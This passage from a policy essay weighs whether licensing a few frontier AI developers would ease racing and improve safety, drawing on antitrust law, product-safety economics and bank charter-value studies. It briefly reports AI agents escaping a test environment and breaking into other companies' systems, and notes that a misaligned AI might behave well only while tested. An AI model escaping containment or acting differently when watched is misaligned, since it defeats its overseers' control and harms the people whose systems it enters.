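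Foreign rivals are a more immediate problem. American licensing would not bind Chinese developers, who are close behind. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that the American lead over foreign models has shrunk from 12 to 18 months to four to six months. He attributes part of the change to *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

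How much this weakens the case for licensing depends on who is second. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when all teams know each other's ability, the leader considers only the gap between itself and the runner-up. If three American labs are within weeks of one another and a Chinese lab is five months behind, the pressure on the leader comes from the other two American labs. A cap that kept all three and shut out the fourth and fifth American labs would not reduce that pressure. A cap that left only one American lab would reduce it somewhat, and the remaining pressure would come from the Chinese lab.

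Distillation also gives a developer a reason to wait. A White House official has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, so a lab that rushes to release a model may also be helping its rivals catch up. A lab could delay this by releasing the model only to trusted partners at first. But Just Security points out that access to any one of several comparable American models could be enough for distillation, so one developer's restraint achieves little unless the others also hold back. Having fewer frontier developers would help, since fewer would need to show this restraint.

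Governments may also care more about winning than companies do. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of technology races between states, finds that a state that is behind will usually wait until it has caught up before using a risky technology, provided that it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. A very hostile and capable state may not wait. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the international nuclear agency, models a deal to address this, in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the state behind it agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. The deal makes second place more valuable to a foreign state, which a domestic licence cannot bind.

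AI that speeds up AI research is the hardest case for those who expect fewer rivals to ease the race. If a better model makes its owner's research faster, a small lead can grow until second place is worth very little, and no licence can protect the runner-up from that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that this process, known as *recursive self-improvement*, has made AI advance drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code.

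Labs may also become surer of what they gain by cutting corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the atomic bomb as a precedent. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942, American planners could forecast when they would have a bomb, and secrecy and spending had risen sharply. The example fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have increased secrecy and spending even without any change in the science.

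The shrinking foreign lead suggests that being first in AI is not yet decisive. Rivals can copy most of a breakthrough within half a year, so second place is still worth a good deal. But if AI were doing most of the research, a five-month lead could settle the race, and even two licensed labs would have strong reasons to skip the test.

### Agreeing to slow down

Developers could instead agree among themselves to slow down. Both labs in the example would benefit. When second place is worth 20, each gets 60 if both test and 50 if both skip. If they face the same choice with every new model, a lab that breaks the agreement gains 6 once and then loses 10 each time its rival retaliates. The threat of retaliation can sustain an agreement, as long as the labs can see what the others are doing and expect the contest to continue. A lab that thinks the next model will decide the contest has no reason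 to fear retaliation.

Agreements are also easier with fewer parties, which gives a licensed oligopoly an indirect advantage. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that coordination is as hard as people say, since four of the people supposedly trapped in the race are themselves warning of a huge and imminent risk. She is right that the group is small, but the example shows how each of them could sincerely want a slower race and also be right that slowing down alone would mostly benefit the others.

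In his September essay, Amodei proposes an agreement of this kind. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators immediately. The frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. He was motivated partly by a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two other companies' systems. He argues that another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

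Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown does tend to preserve the companies' current ranking. But Karpf also reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of the companies it would hold back, responded favourably. They may share Amodei's fears, and they may also have noticed that their own companies would save money if everyone spent less on the race.

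A limit on the rate of progress would also need a way to measure it. If the measure missed part of what makes models capable, labs could stay within the limit and keep racing on whatever the measure left out.

### The antitrust problem

Any such agreement may be illegal in the United States. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but agreements to restrict output are usually illegal *per se*, meaning a court will not consider the reasons for them. Felstead explains that a pause is, in form, an agreement to restrict output. Even a court that did consider the reasons might reject safety as a defence, as the Supreme Court did when an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public. The features that would make a pause effective, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff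 prove that an agreement existed.

Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The suit came about a week after Amodei's essay.

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had already introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in July. The bill would let companies share information about serious AI risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing those risks. They would have to notify the Justice Department in advance and, if sued, prove that they had acted in good faith. The Attorney General could ask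 a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the risks overall.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

The Just Security article, whose authors' institute advised the bill's sponsors, argues that these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. The bill's text gives some reason for doubt. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department but would not need its approval, and the notices would stay secret. The *One Pager* (2026) on the bill from Senator Adam Schiff's office lists price-fixing and dividing up markets among the things that would remain illegal, but the clause that rules them out applies only to sharing information. For agreements to delay, the main protection is the exclusive-purpose requirement, and a court would have to determine whether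 three companies postponed their models for safety or to keep selling the old ones.

Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He was giving a personal opinion, but the suspicion is justified. Cartels usually fail because members cheat or new firms enter. A cap on licences would keep new firms out, and an antitrust exemption would let the existing ones agree openly on how much to produce. Together they could protect a cartel better than either would alone.

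Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. Several preferred guidance from the enforcement agencies, and one warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, as the September lawsuit shows.

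A legal duty would avoid most of this trouble. Felstead notes that if a statute required every frontier developer to stop when a model crossed a specified threshold, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. The statute would also bind a developer that refused to join an agreement. Amodei has moved in this direction, proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a rule could be a condition of a licence, but it would not require a cap or protected profits. In the two-lab example, a law requiring the test would stop both labs from skipping it even if second place were worth nothing, and it could apply in the same way to any number of labs.

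## Customers' demand for safety when rivals are shut out

Competition can also make developers more careful if, as Frazier argues, customers leave a less safe developer for a safer rival. Customers do this in some markets, but in others they can't judge safety, or they prefer a product that is worse for everyone else.

### Whether the number of sellers matters

In the standard economic model of product safety, the number of sellers does not affect how safe the product is (Daughety and Reinganum 2016, *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety*). Buyers know how dangerous the product is and subtract the expected harm from what they are willing to pay. Suppose a safety feature costs $3 per unit and spares each buyer $5 in expected harm. A monopolist will add it because it can then raise the price by $5. A firm with many competitors will add it because otherwise its buyers will go to a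 firm that has. Both choose the level of care *x* that minimises *c*(*x*) + *h*(*x*), the production cost plus the expected harm per unit, so their products are equally safe, although the monopolist charges too much and sells too little.

This economic model fits AI badly. Buyers often can't see how safe an AI model is, and Daughety and Reinganum note that a firm will spend nothing on safety if buyers can't observe it and the firm owes no damages. The economic model also assumes that safety adds to the cost of every unit, but training an AI model to make fewer dangerous mistakes costs about the same for a thousand users as for fifty million.

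The fixed cost of safety training favours large firms. If a $100 million training programme is worth $3 to each of 50 million users, a developer that serves all of them could charge $150 million more in total and would run it. If five developers had 10 million users each, each could charge only $30 million more, and none would run it. *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall’Ara and Sartori, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the quality of digital goods in general. In its model, a monopolist invests too little in its best product, and competition makes this worse because a firm can then charge only for its advantage over the second-best product.

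The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less than a newcomer from improving its product, because the improvement partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Suppose a group of customers brings the only licensed developer $900 million a year in profit, and would bring $1 billion if its model were safer. The developer would gain $100 million from the improvement. A rival that could win a third of those customers with a safer model would gain about $330 million, less whatever it lost if the incumbent cut its price. If the improvement costs $200 million, only the rival has a reason to make it.

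This *replacement effect* is strongest when there is only one licence. Three licensed developers can still take customers from one another, so a cap of three would preserve much of the incentive. But it would remove the threat from outsiders, and an incumbent that might lose the whole $900 million to a newcomer has much more reason to improve than one that can only gain another $100 million.

### Which buyers determine the level of safety

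Even when customers value safety, a monopolist may respond to the wrong customers. In 1975 the economist Michael Spence showed that a monopolist sets quality to suit its marginal buyers, the ones who would leave if the price rose slightly. It ignores how much its other customers value higher quality, because the price doesn't reflect that value.

Suppose a developer charges all its customers the same price, and ignore the cost of serving them:

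| | 40 hospitals | 60 marketing agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Each would pay for the current model | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Each would pay extra for a safer one | $40,000 | $5,000 |

The developer does best by charging $70,000 and selling to everyone, which brings in $7 million. A safer model would be worth $1.9 million more to the customers as a group. But the developer can raise its price by only $5,000 before the agencies leave, so it gains $500,000. If the safety work costs $1 million, the developer won't do it.

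The result reverses if the hospitals are the hesitant buyers. Suppose they would pay $70,000 for the current model and the agencies $100,000, and each group would pay the same extra amount for safety as before. By making the model safer, the developer could raise its price from $70,000 to $105,000 and keep every customer. It would gain $3.5 million from an improvement worth $1.9 million to its customers, so it might spend too much on safety.

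Hua and Spier (2020), in *Product safety, contracts, and liability*, find a similar reversal when some customers have more accidents than others. The firm accepts liability in its contracts and invests efficiently in safety if the accident-prone customers gain least from the product, but disclaims liability and invests too little if they gain most.

Which case describes AI probably depends on how far adoption has gone. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, expect businesses and governments to be more averse to risk than consumers. While cautious institutions are still deciding whether to adopt AI, even a monopolist has to reassure them. Once they depend on AI, they are no longer marginal customers, and the monopolist has less reason to reassure them.

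Competition could help at that stage, because a rival could specialise in hospitals. A monopolist could also sell hospitals a safer version at a higher price. But Dall'Ara and Sartori's monopolist makes its cheaper versions worse so that customers willing to pay more don't choose them. If safety were one of the features it made worse, the customers paying least would get the least safe version.

### Reputation needs both rivals and profits

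Customers usually learn about safety from accidents, so much of their influence comes through a firm's reputation. In *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, Chen and Hua (2017) model a market where each customer has a favourite product but will switch if it becomes too expensive or too dangerous. They find that competition can weaken firms' incentive to make their products safe, depending on what makes the market more competitive.

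A good reputation is worth less if products become more alike. Chen and Hua (2015) explain in the working-paper version that similar products push prices down, which leaves a firm less profit to protect. Suppose a developer could save $30 million by cutting a safety programme, but doing so would raise the chance of a serious incident by 10 percentage points. If an incident would cost a year's profit, a developer that earns $400 million a year would expect to lose $40 million and would keep the programme. If a near-identical rival pushed its profit down to $200 million, the expected loss would fall to $20 million and the developer would cut the programme.

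A developer with no rivals might cut the programme too. It may earn $1 billion a year, but its customers can only tolerate the incident or stop using AI. If a tenth of them stopped, the expected loss would be only $10 million. Reputation encourages safety most between these two extremes, where customers can switch to a rival and the firm earns enough from them for losing them to matter.

Adding more firms has a less predictable effect in Chen and Hua's model. It reduces the benefit of a good reputation, but it may raise or lower what a firm gains by cutting safety. The legal liability needed to keep firms careful can therefore rise and then fall as the number of firms grows. For AI, how much the licensed models differ may thus matter as much as how many licences there are.

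### How demand reaches an AI provider

Tsoy's model of a single provider and its competing business customers, here travel agencies, shows how demand for safety reaches the provider. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. It negotiates a fee separately with each agency.
3. Each agency adds safety training of its own.
4. The agencies compete for travellers.

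When a model causes an accident, the agencies face fines or damage to their reputations, and the provider faces neither. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because agencies will pay more for a model that causes fewer accidents.

An agency's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β, where *n* is the amount of data the provider uses for safety training and *k* is the amount the agency adds. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's data is less relevant to the agency's work, and β measures how quickly more data reduces errors. Each agency adds just enough to reach a target level of safety. If the target is 100 and the provider's training contributes 60, the agency adds 40. If the provider raises its contribution to 80, the agency cuts its own to 20 and the chatbot is no safer. The provider's training improves safety only once it contributes more than the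 level the agencies would have reached anyway.

The provider may invest too little because it pays for the training but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose the training costs $7 million and raises the agencies' combined profits by $10 million before fees. If the provider can recover only half of that in fees, it gets $5 million and won't do the training. The agencies would be better off paying it $8 million between them, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has decided.

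In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a market with several providers and finds that competition doesn't change safety investment, even though a provider with more bargaining power keeps more of the benefit and invests more. Rivals give each agency a better alternative if negotiations fail. This lowers fees, but by the same amount however much the provider has spent on safety. On this account, a licence that removed rival providers would cost businesses more without changing safety.

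That conclusion depends heavily on how Tsoy sets up the sketch. Frazier expects providers to win customers by being safer, but in the sketch they can't, because providers and agencies pair up before anyone invests in safety. The sketch also doesn't seem to account for each provider having fewer customers when there are more providers. In the main model, a provider with fewer customers has less reason to invest.

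The analysis covers only minor errors that become rarer at a predictable rate as training data increases, so none of its results show whether a provider would spend enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition for staff also spreads safe practices. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

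Competition for researchers could push companies to do safety work that customers would never pay for. A researcher may refuse to join a company that ignores catastrophic risks, even if its chatbot is excellent. Because such researchers are scarce, a few refusals could matter. But candidates can reward only what they can see, and it is easier to see that a company has published a commitment than to see whether it keeps it.

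The evidence for this is weak. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company this account makes look good, and he doesn't say which practices spread this way or when. Even if several labs did adopt the same practice, they may have been responding to the same governments, journalists and lawsuits rather than copying one another. For example, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access close to an employee's, but Amodei notes that a White House accord also advocated similar steps across the industry. If other labs now admit evaluators, they may be responding to Anthropic, the White House or both.

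A better test would be whether the labs that had lost the most recruits were the first to adopt practices that no government had asked for. If the race to the top is real, it could survive a cap that left several developers, since they would still compete for staff. But under the cap, nobody could start a new lab with higher standards, as Anthropic's founders set out to do.

### When customers want less safety

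In some markets customers reward firms for being lax. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 licensed stations in New York State. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations can't compete on price. Drivers want to pass, and a driver whose car fails is less likely to return to that station the following year.

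Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.09 percentage points, controlling for the car's type, age and mileage. Because only 7 percent of cars failed, this small increase means that roughly one failing car in 80 passed instead. Competition for customers seems to have been responsible, since nearby competitors had no such effect on stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and almost none on newer cars, whose tests are harder to manipulate.

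Competition had a much larger effect in Chile, where many local markets began with a single station. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, compared inspections before and after the government let in another firm. The pass rate for emissions tests rose from 90 percent to about 95 percent, so stations rejected about half as many polluting cars. Air pollution rose by about 20 percent. Most of the damage came when a monopoly became a duopoly, which may explain why Bennett and colleagues found a much smaller effect in New York, where most stations already had many competitors.

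These Chilean stations were licensed oligopolists. Each could lose its concession for cheating, and inspectors visited about once a week. In Barahona and colleagues' model, two stations would earn more if both stayed honest than if both cheated, since they would share the same drivers either way and cheating puts their concessions at risk. But either can win customers by being more lenient, so both may end up cheating. The paper recommends giving each local market to a single firm, chosen by competitive tender.

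Credit ratings are a less certain example. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate those bonds, and the companies prefer high ratings. Moody's and S&P dominated the industry until a third agency, Fitch, gained a substantial share. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that the two incumbents' ratings then rose and became worse at predicting default. But Fitch may have grown fastest where ratings would have risen anyway, and the evidence from government debt is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did.

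AI developers face some of the same pressure. A user who wants help with hacking will prefer whichever model provides it, and many law-abiding users dislike frequent refusals. A developer that tightens its safeguards may lose both groups to a more permissive rival. The pressure is probably weaker than in vehicle testing, because developers can also compete on price and ability.

The companies that check AI developers are a closer match. If the FRONTIER Act passes and the largest developers can choose among competing licensed verifiers, those developers will be in much the same position as a driver choosing where to have a car tested.

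### What customers will pay for

Rivalry for customers can increase spending on private safety, particularly when the buyer is a business that can test the model and bears the losses from the model's mistakes. Gertz and Kilcrease expect that consumers will often know much less than the developer about a product's risks, so rivalry does less for them. It has no direct effect on the safety of models that a developer uses only internally, because those models have no customers.

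Customers' willingness to wait for a model depends on what the developer does with the extra time. A hospital might wait an extra month for a model that makes fewer errors in patients' records. It gains almost nothing from a month spent testing whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, and it may switch to a rival that has released a newer model.

Customers have even less reason to pay for public safety. Suppose a bank paid an extra $1 million a year to buy from a lab that is more careful about catastrophic risks. The less careful lab would still be operating, so the bank would be almost as exposed as before, and it would share any small reduction in risk with everyone else. A few buyers might pay on principle, but most would wait for others to do it.

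Governments are the main exception, because they buy AI and also have to deal with the public's losses. Gertz and Kilcrease recommend that governments use their purchases to demand safer systems. A government can do this most easily when it has several suppliers, but a tight cap on licences could leave it with only one.

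## Banks and the value of a charter they could lose

A licence can make a developer careful even when its customers don't care about safety, because losing the licence would cost it years of profit. Economists have studied this incentive mostly in banks, whose licences are called charters. Governments have repeatedly opened banking to new competitors, which made existing charters less valuable, and researchers have looked at whether the banks then took more risks.

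### When cutting safety pays

If a firm expects its licence to bring in extra profits of *π* a year indefinitely, and discounts future money at a rate *r*, the licence's franchise value (what those profits are worth today) is

*V* = *π*/*r*.

Suppose that cutting some safety work brings an immediate gain *G* but adds Δ*p* to the chance of losing the licence. A firm that cares only about profit will cut the work if

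*G* > Δ*p* × *V*.

In a hypothetical example, a licence that protects profits of $10 billion a year is worth $100 billion at a discount rate of 10 percent. If a shortcut on safety would gain the firm $15 billion, the firm will take it unless the shortcut raises the chance of losing the licence by more than 15 percentage points. If new competitors reduced the profits to $2 billion a year, the licence would be worth only $20 billion and the threshold would rise to 75 points. An increase of 30 points would therefore deter the protected firm but not the firm with new competitors.

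The profits also have to be secure. Suppose the firm has a 20 percent chance each year of losing its protected position however well it behaves, perhaps because a new government favours someone else. That chance has the same effect as a higher discount rate, so $10 billion a year is now worth about $33 billion and the threshold is 45 points.

Higher profits do not discourage cutting safety if the gain from doing so rises in proportion. Suppose a shortcut lets a developer release a model three months early and collect an extra three months' profit. The gain is $2.5 billion if the developer earns $10 billion a year and $500 million if it earns $2 billion. Both gains are 2.5 percent of the franchise value, so the threshold is 2.5 percentage points in each case. Franchise value therefore discourages shortcuts that save a fixed sum, such as cancelling a testing programme, more than it discourages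 a rush to market.

It also leaves out harm to everyone else. Suppose the $15 billion shortcut raises the chance of an accident by 5 percentage points, and the accident would do $1 trillion of damage to other people and lose the firm its $100 billion licence. The expected damage to others is $50 billion, but the firm expects to lose only $5 billion, so it still takes the shortcut. The licence would have to be worth $300 billion to deter the firm, which means protected profits of $30 billion a year. Even then, the firm would take a $15 billion shortcut that added 2 percentage points of risk, although the expected damage to others would be $20 billion. A heavier fine might not help, because a firm can't pay more than it is worth.

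### Why competition can make banks gamble

*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) explains how competition between banks can lead to this kind of risk-taking. In its model, a bank takes deposits, pays interest on them and invests the money either prudently or in a gamble. The gamble earns less on average, but the bank keeps the winnings if the gamble succeeds, while the depositors or their insurer bear most of the loss if it fails. At the end of each period, a regulator inspects the bank and closes it if it can't repay its depositors.

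Competition matters because banks attract depositors by offering higher interest. In an invented example, a bank has $100 million in deposits and none of its own money invested. Prudent loans earn 8 percent, while a gamble earns 14 percent four times out of five and otherwise loses 40 percent, for an average return of 3.2 percent. The bank values a dollar of profit next year at 90 cents today.

| | Depositors get 3% | Depositors get 7% |
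|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit from prudent loans | $5 million | $1 million |
| Expected profit this year from the gamble | $8.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Immediate gain from gambling | $3.8 million | $4.6 million |
| Value of the future profits at stake | $45 million | $9 million |
| Expected loss of future profits (one chance in five) | $9 million | $1.8 million |
| What the bank does | Lends prudently | Gambles |

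Once competition pushes the interest rate above 5.6 percent, the bank switches to gambling because it has less to lose, even though the gamble is no better than before.

Regulators usually respond by making banks invest more of their own money. Hellmann and colleagues find that this has two opposing effects. A bank has more to lose if a gamble fails, but the extra money is expensive to raise, which lowers the bank's future profits and therefore the value of its charter. If the bank cares enough about the future, the second effect is larger and the rule encourages gambling.

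An expensive condition on an AI licence could backfire in the same way. In the earlier example, a rule that cost the developer $8 billion a year would reduce its protected profits from $10 billion to $2 billion, making it more willing to take any shortcut that the rule didn't cover. A one-time fee paid when the government issues the licence would not have this effect, because it would not reduce later profits. Hellmann and colleagues suggest such a fee to discourage further entry and preserve franchise value.

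They are less enthusiastic about limiting the number of banks alone. Fewer banks would mean higher profits, but each could still raise its interest rate to take depositors from the others. A bank that plans to gamble gains most from raising its rate, because it expects to earn more on each deposit. They recommend combining a ceiling on deposit rates with capital requirements. A cap on AI licences would have a similar weakness, because the licensed developers could still compete away the profits meant to make them careful.

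### What banks did when competition changed

*Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) was an early test of the theory. Keeley argued that growing competition had reduced the value of American bank charters, and that banks responded by choosing riskier assets and holding less capital. In his data, risk rose as charter values fell. The theory predicts this, but the result isn't conclusive, because making bad loans also lowers a bank's value.

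Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, used changes in the law to deal with this problem. For most of the 20th century, American states kept out banks from other states. Between 1982 and 1995 they removed these barriers haphazardly, often admitting banks from a few states at a time. California, for example, let in banks from Arizona and five other states in 1987 and added Idaho a year later. Because banks tend to expand near their headquarters, Arizona's banks were a bigger threat to banks in southern California than to those in the north.

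The study covered 446 banking companies from 1987 to 1995 and compared companies in the same state and year, so a local recession could not explain the differences between them. A company at the 75th percentile of exposure to new competition had a share price about 48 percent more volatile than it would have had at the 25th percentile. Its expected losses on its worst trading days were higher by a similar amount.

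Profits and charter values also fell, as the theory predicts. But Jiang and colleagues found that banks also lent more to new customers, so some of the extra risk may have come from knowing less about these borrowers. Share prices are an indirect measure of risk-taking. They could have become more volatile because investors didn't know which banks would survive the new competition, even if no bank had changed its lending.

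The best evidence on barriers to entry comes from the 19th century. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, studied a period when the United States had no central bank, federal deposit insurance or bank bailouts. Anyone founding a national bank had to raise at least $50,000 in a town of up to 6,000 people and $100,000 in a slightly larger one, so the cost of entry doubled when a new census put a town above 6,000. Banks already in the town did not have to raise more, so any change in their behaviour must have come from the change in potential competition.

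Carlson and colleagues compared towns just above the line with towns just below it, which had similar economies and had been growing at similar rates. Over the following decade, the towns above the line gained 0.21 to 0.27 fewer new national banks on average. This is a large difference, because more than 95 percent of the towns started with only one or two national banks.

The existing banks in the towns with higher barriers were about 8 percentage points less likely to fail. They held more capital relative to their loans and had seized less collateral from borrowers who couldn't pay. But their loans grew 12 to 15 percentage points more slowly, against average growth of about 27 percent, and the surrounding areas had lower farm output. Protection seems to have made the banks safer but harmed their customers considerably.

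Banks slowed their lending soon after the census results came out, even in towns where the number of banks then stayed the same. The threat of a new bank alone apparently affected their behaviour. A cap on AI licences might likewise affect incumbents as soon as the government announced it, before it had rejected any applicants.

The 8-point estimate is probably imprecise. It relies on about 1,100 observations of banks in towns near the line, which would include only about 45 failures at the whole sample's average rate of 4 percent over a decade. In *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"*, Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2024) reproduced the result on failures using the original data and code. Some other results were more fragile. For example, the effect on lending was mostly no longer statistically significant when they removed the most extreme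 1 percent of values at each end.

### The case that competition makes banks safer

In 2005 the economists John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò argued that the usual theory leaves out borrowers. A bank with little competition charges more for loans, which may lead borrowers to take bigger risks.

Suppose a business borrows $100,000. It can choose a safe project that earns $20,000, or a risky one that has a 70 percent chance of earning $25,000 and otherwise loses everything, causing the business to default. At 5 percent interest, the safe project leaves the business with $15,000 and the risky one with an average of $14,000, so it chooses the safe one. At 12 percent, the safe project leaves $8,000 and the risky one an average of $9,100. The higher interest rate therefore leads the business to choose the risky project, which exposes the bank to a 30 percent chance of default.

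AI developers don't lend to their customers, so this argument applies to them only loosely. A start-up that pays more for a licensed model might cut the staff who check the model's work. That would cause more everyday mistakes, but it has little to do with whether the developer tests for catastrophic risks.

David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo combined the two theories in 2010. Lower interest rates make borrowers safer, but they also reduce the bank's income from loans that are repaid, which it needs to cover its losses on the others. The relationship between competition and bank failure can therefore be U-shaped, with failures becoming rarer at first as competition increases and then more common.

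If risk in AI followed a similar U-shaped curve, the effect of capping the number of developers would depend on how many there were already. Nobody knows what number would be safest. In the 19th-century towns, bank failures seem to have risen when a town's one or two banks faced the threat of a new competitor, so if there was a U-shape, the safest number of banks was very small.

Other evidence favours competition more directly. Furlong and Kwan (2005) report in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* that Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan found that banks' loan losses fell after states let them open branches more widely. Better-run banks grew by taking business from worse ones. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2004 comparison of countries that found banking crises were more likely where barriers to new banks were higher, although other differences between the countries could explain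 the result.

Across studies, the average estimated effect of bank competition on financial stability is close to zero. In *Another Look at "Bank Competition and Financial Stability"*, Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2019) repeated an earlier analysis of 31 studies and added 35 new ones, giving 1,360 estimates in total. They converted each estimate to a partial correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when competition goes with stability. The averages were between −0.009 and −0.001, much smaller in size than the 0.07 they treat as a small effect. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to favour some results over others, did not produce a large effect.

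### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as competition. Some researchers look at the market share of the largest banks, some at how far prices exceed costs, and others at whether the law lets new banks in. These measures can move in opposite directions. Jayaratne and Strahan found that removing legal barriers made banking more concentrated, so a researcher using market shares would record a more open market as less competitive.

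The measures of safety differ too. A bank can have few bad loans but so little capital that a small loss would ruin it. Bandaranayake and colleagues list measures including bad loans, capital, the volatility of profits and national banking crises. There is no reason to expect competition to affect them all the same way.

Reforms that let a bank operate in more places increase competition, but they also let the bank spread its loans over more local economies, which makes it safer. A crisis that wipes out weak banks also leaves a more concentrated market, which can make concentration appear to cause risk. When Jiang and colleagues used simpler measures that treated all the banks in a state alike, they found no significant effect of competition on risk.

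The importance of franchise value may also depend on how well governments regulate banks. Furlong and Kwan studied American banks from 1986 to 2003 and found that a valuable charter did less to restrain risk in the later years, even though charters had become much more valuable. They attribute this to higher capital, closer supervision and investors who charged riskier banks more. If the same is true of AI, the case for protecting developers' profits would weaken as regulation improved.

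An AI licence would be a barrier to entry, so the studies of legal barriers are more relevant than those of market shares. The two with the most careful comparisons both found that banks took more risks when entry became easier. The near-zero average is still a reason for caution, because if franchise value strongly affected banks everywhere, the average should show some of that effect.

### Would the same incentive work on AI developers?

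Franchise value probably matters even when deposits are uninsured and customers have more reason to care what their bank does with the money. Hellmann and colleagues get the same qualitative results without deposit insurance, and the 19th-century banks had none. AI developers have no insured depositors, but they can also impose losses on people who have no say in their decisions.

A bigger problem is that the developer may expect a rescue. Furlong and Kwan note that the largest American banks may have become more valuable because investors expected the government to protect their creditors. This kind of value does not make a bank careful, because it comes from the belief that someone else will pay if the bank fails. A developer whose models run hospitals and military systems might expect similar treatment. If it sees a 50% chance that officials would let it keep its licence after a serious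 failure, a $100 billion licence restrains it only as much as a $50 billion licence it would certainly lose.

Safety failures in AI are also much harder to detect than bank failures. A bank that has lost its depositors' money can't hide the loss for long once they ask for it back, and the regulator in Hellmann and colleagues' model always finds out. A *misaligned* AI system, which pursues goals its developer did not intend, might behave well whenever anyone tests it. Even if it later caused damage, investigators might not be able to show that a particular decision by the developer caused it.

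The table shows how much the $15 billion shortcut would have to raise the chance of a serious safety failure before the developer refused it.

| Chance that a failure costs the developer its licence | Licence worth $100 billion | Licence worth $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 points | 75 points |
| 50% | 30 points | Never refuses |
| 20% | 75 points | Never refuses |
| 10% | Never refuses | Never refuses |

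If the developer had only a 10 percent chance of losing its licence after a failure, it would take the shortcut even if the licence were worth $100 billion and the shortcut made a failure certain. Raising the chance of losing the licence after a failure from 20 to 100 percent would have the same effect as making the licence five times as valuable, without requiring customers to pay higher prices. Delay weakens the incentive further, because at a 10 percent discount rate, losing the licence five years after the shortcut would count for only about 62 percent as much as losing it immediately.

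Protecting developers from competition could make their failures harder to detect. In *Competition and Bank Opacity*, Jiang, Levine and Lin found that when American banks faced more competition, they restated their accounts less often and showed fewer signs of manipulating their provisions for bad loans. This made them easier for regulators and investors to monitor. If the same applied to AI, a cap that doubled the value of a licence but halved the chance of catching a violation would leave the developer's incentive to invest in safety unchanged.

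A developer's time horizon also matters. Many people in AI expect the technology to transform the economy within a few years, and a developer that shares this view may not count on decades of protected profits. Three years of profits at $10 billion a year are worth only about $25 billion, so the threshold for the $15 billion shortcut would be 60 points instead of 15. A developer that is falling behind may have even less to lose. Bankers near insolvency sometimes make desperate investments to try to save the bank, which economists call *gambling on resurrection*, and a licensed developer with a failing product might do the same.

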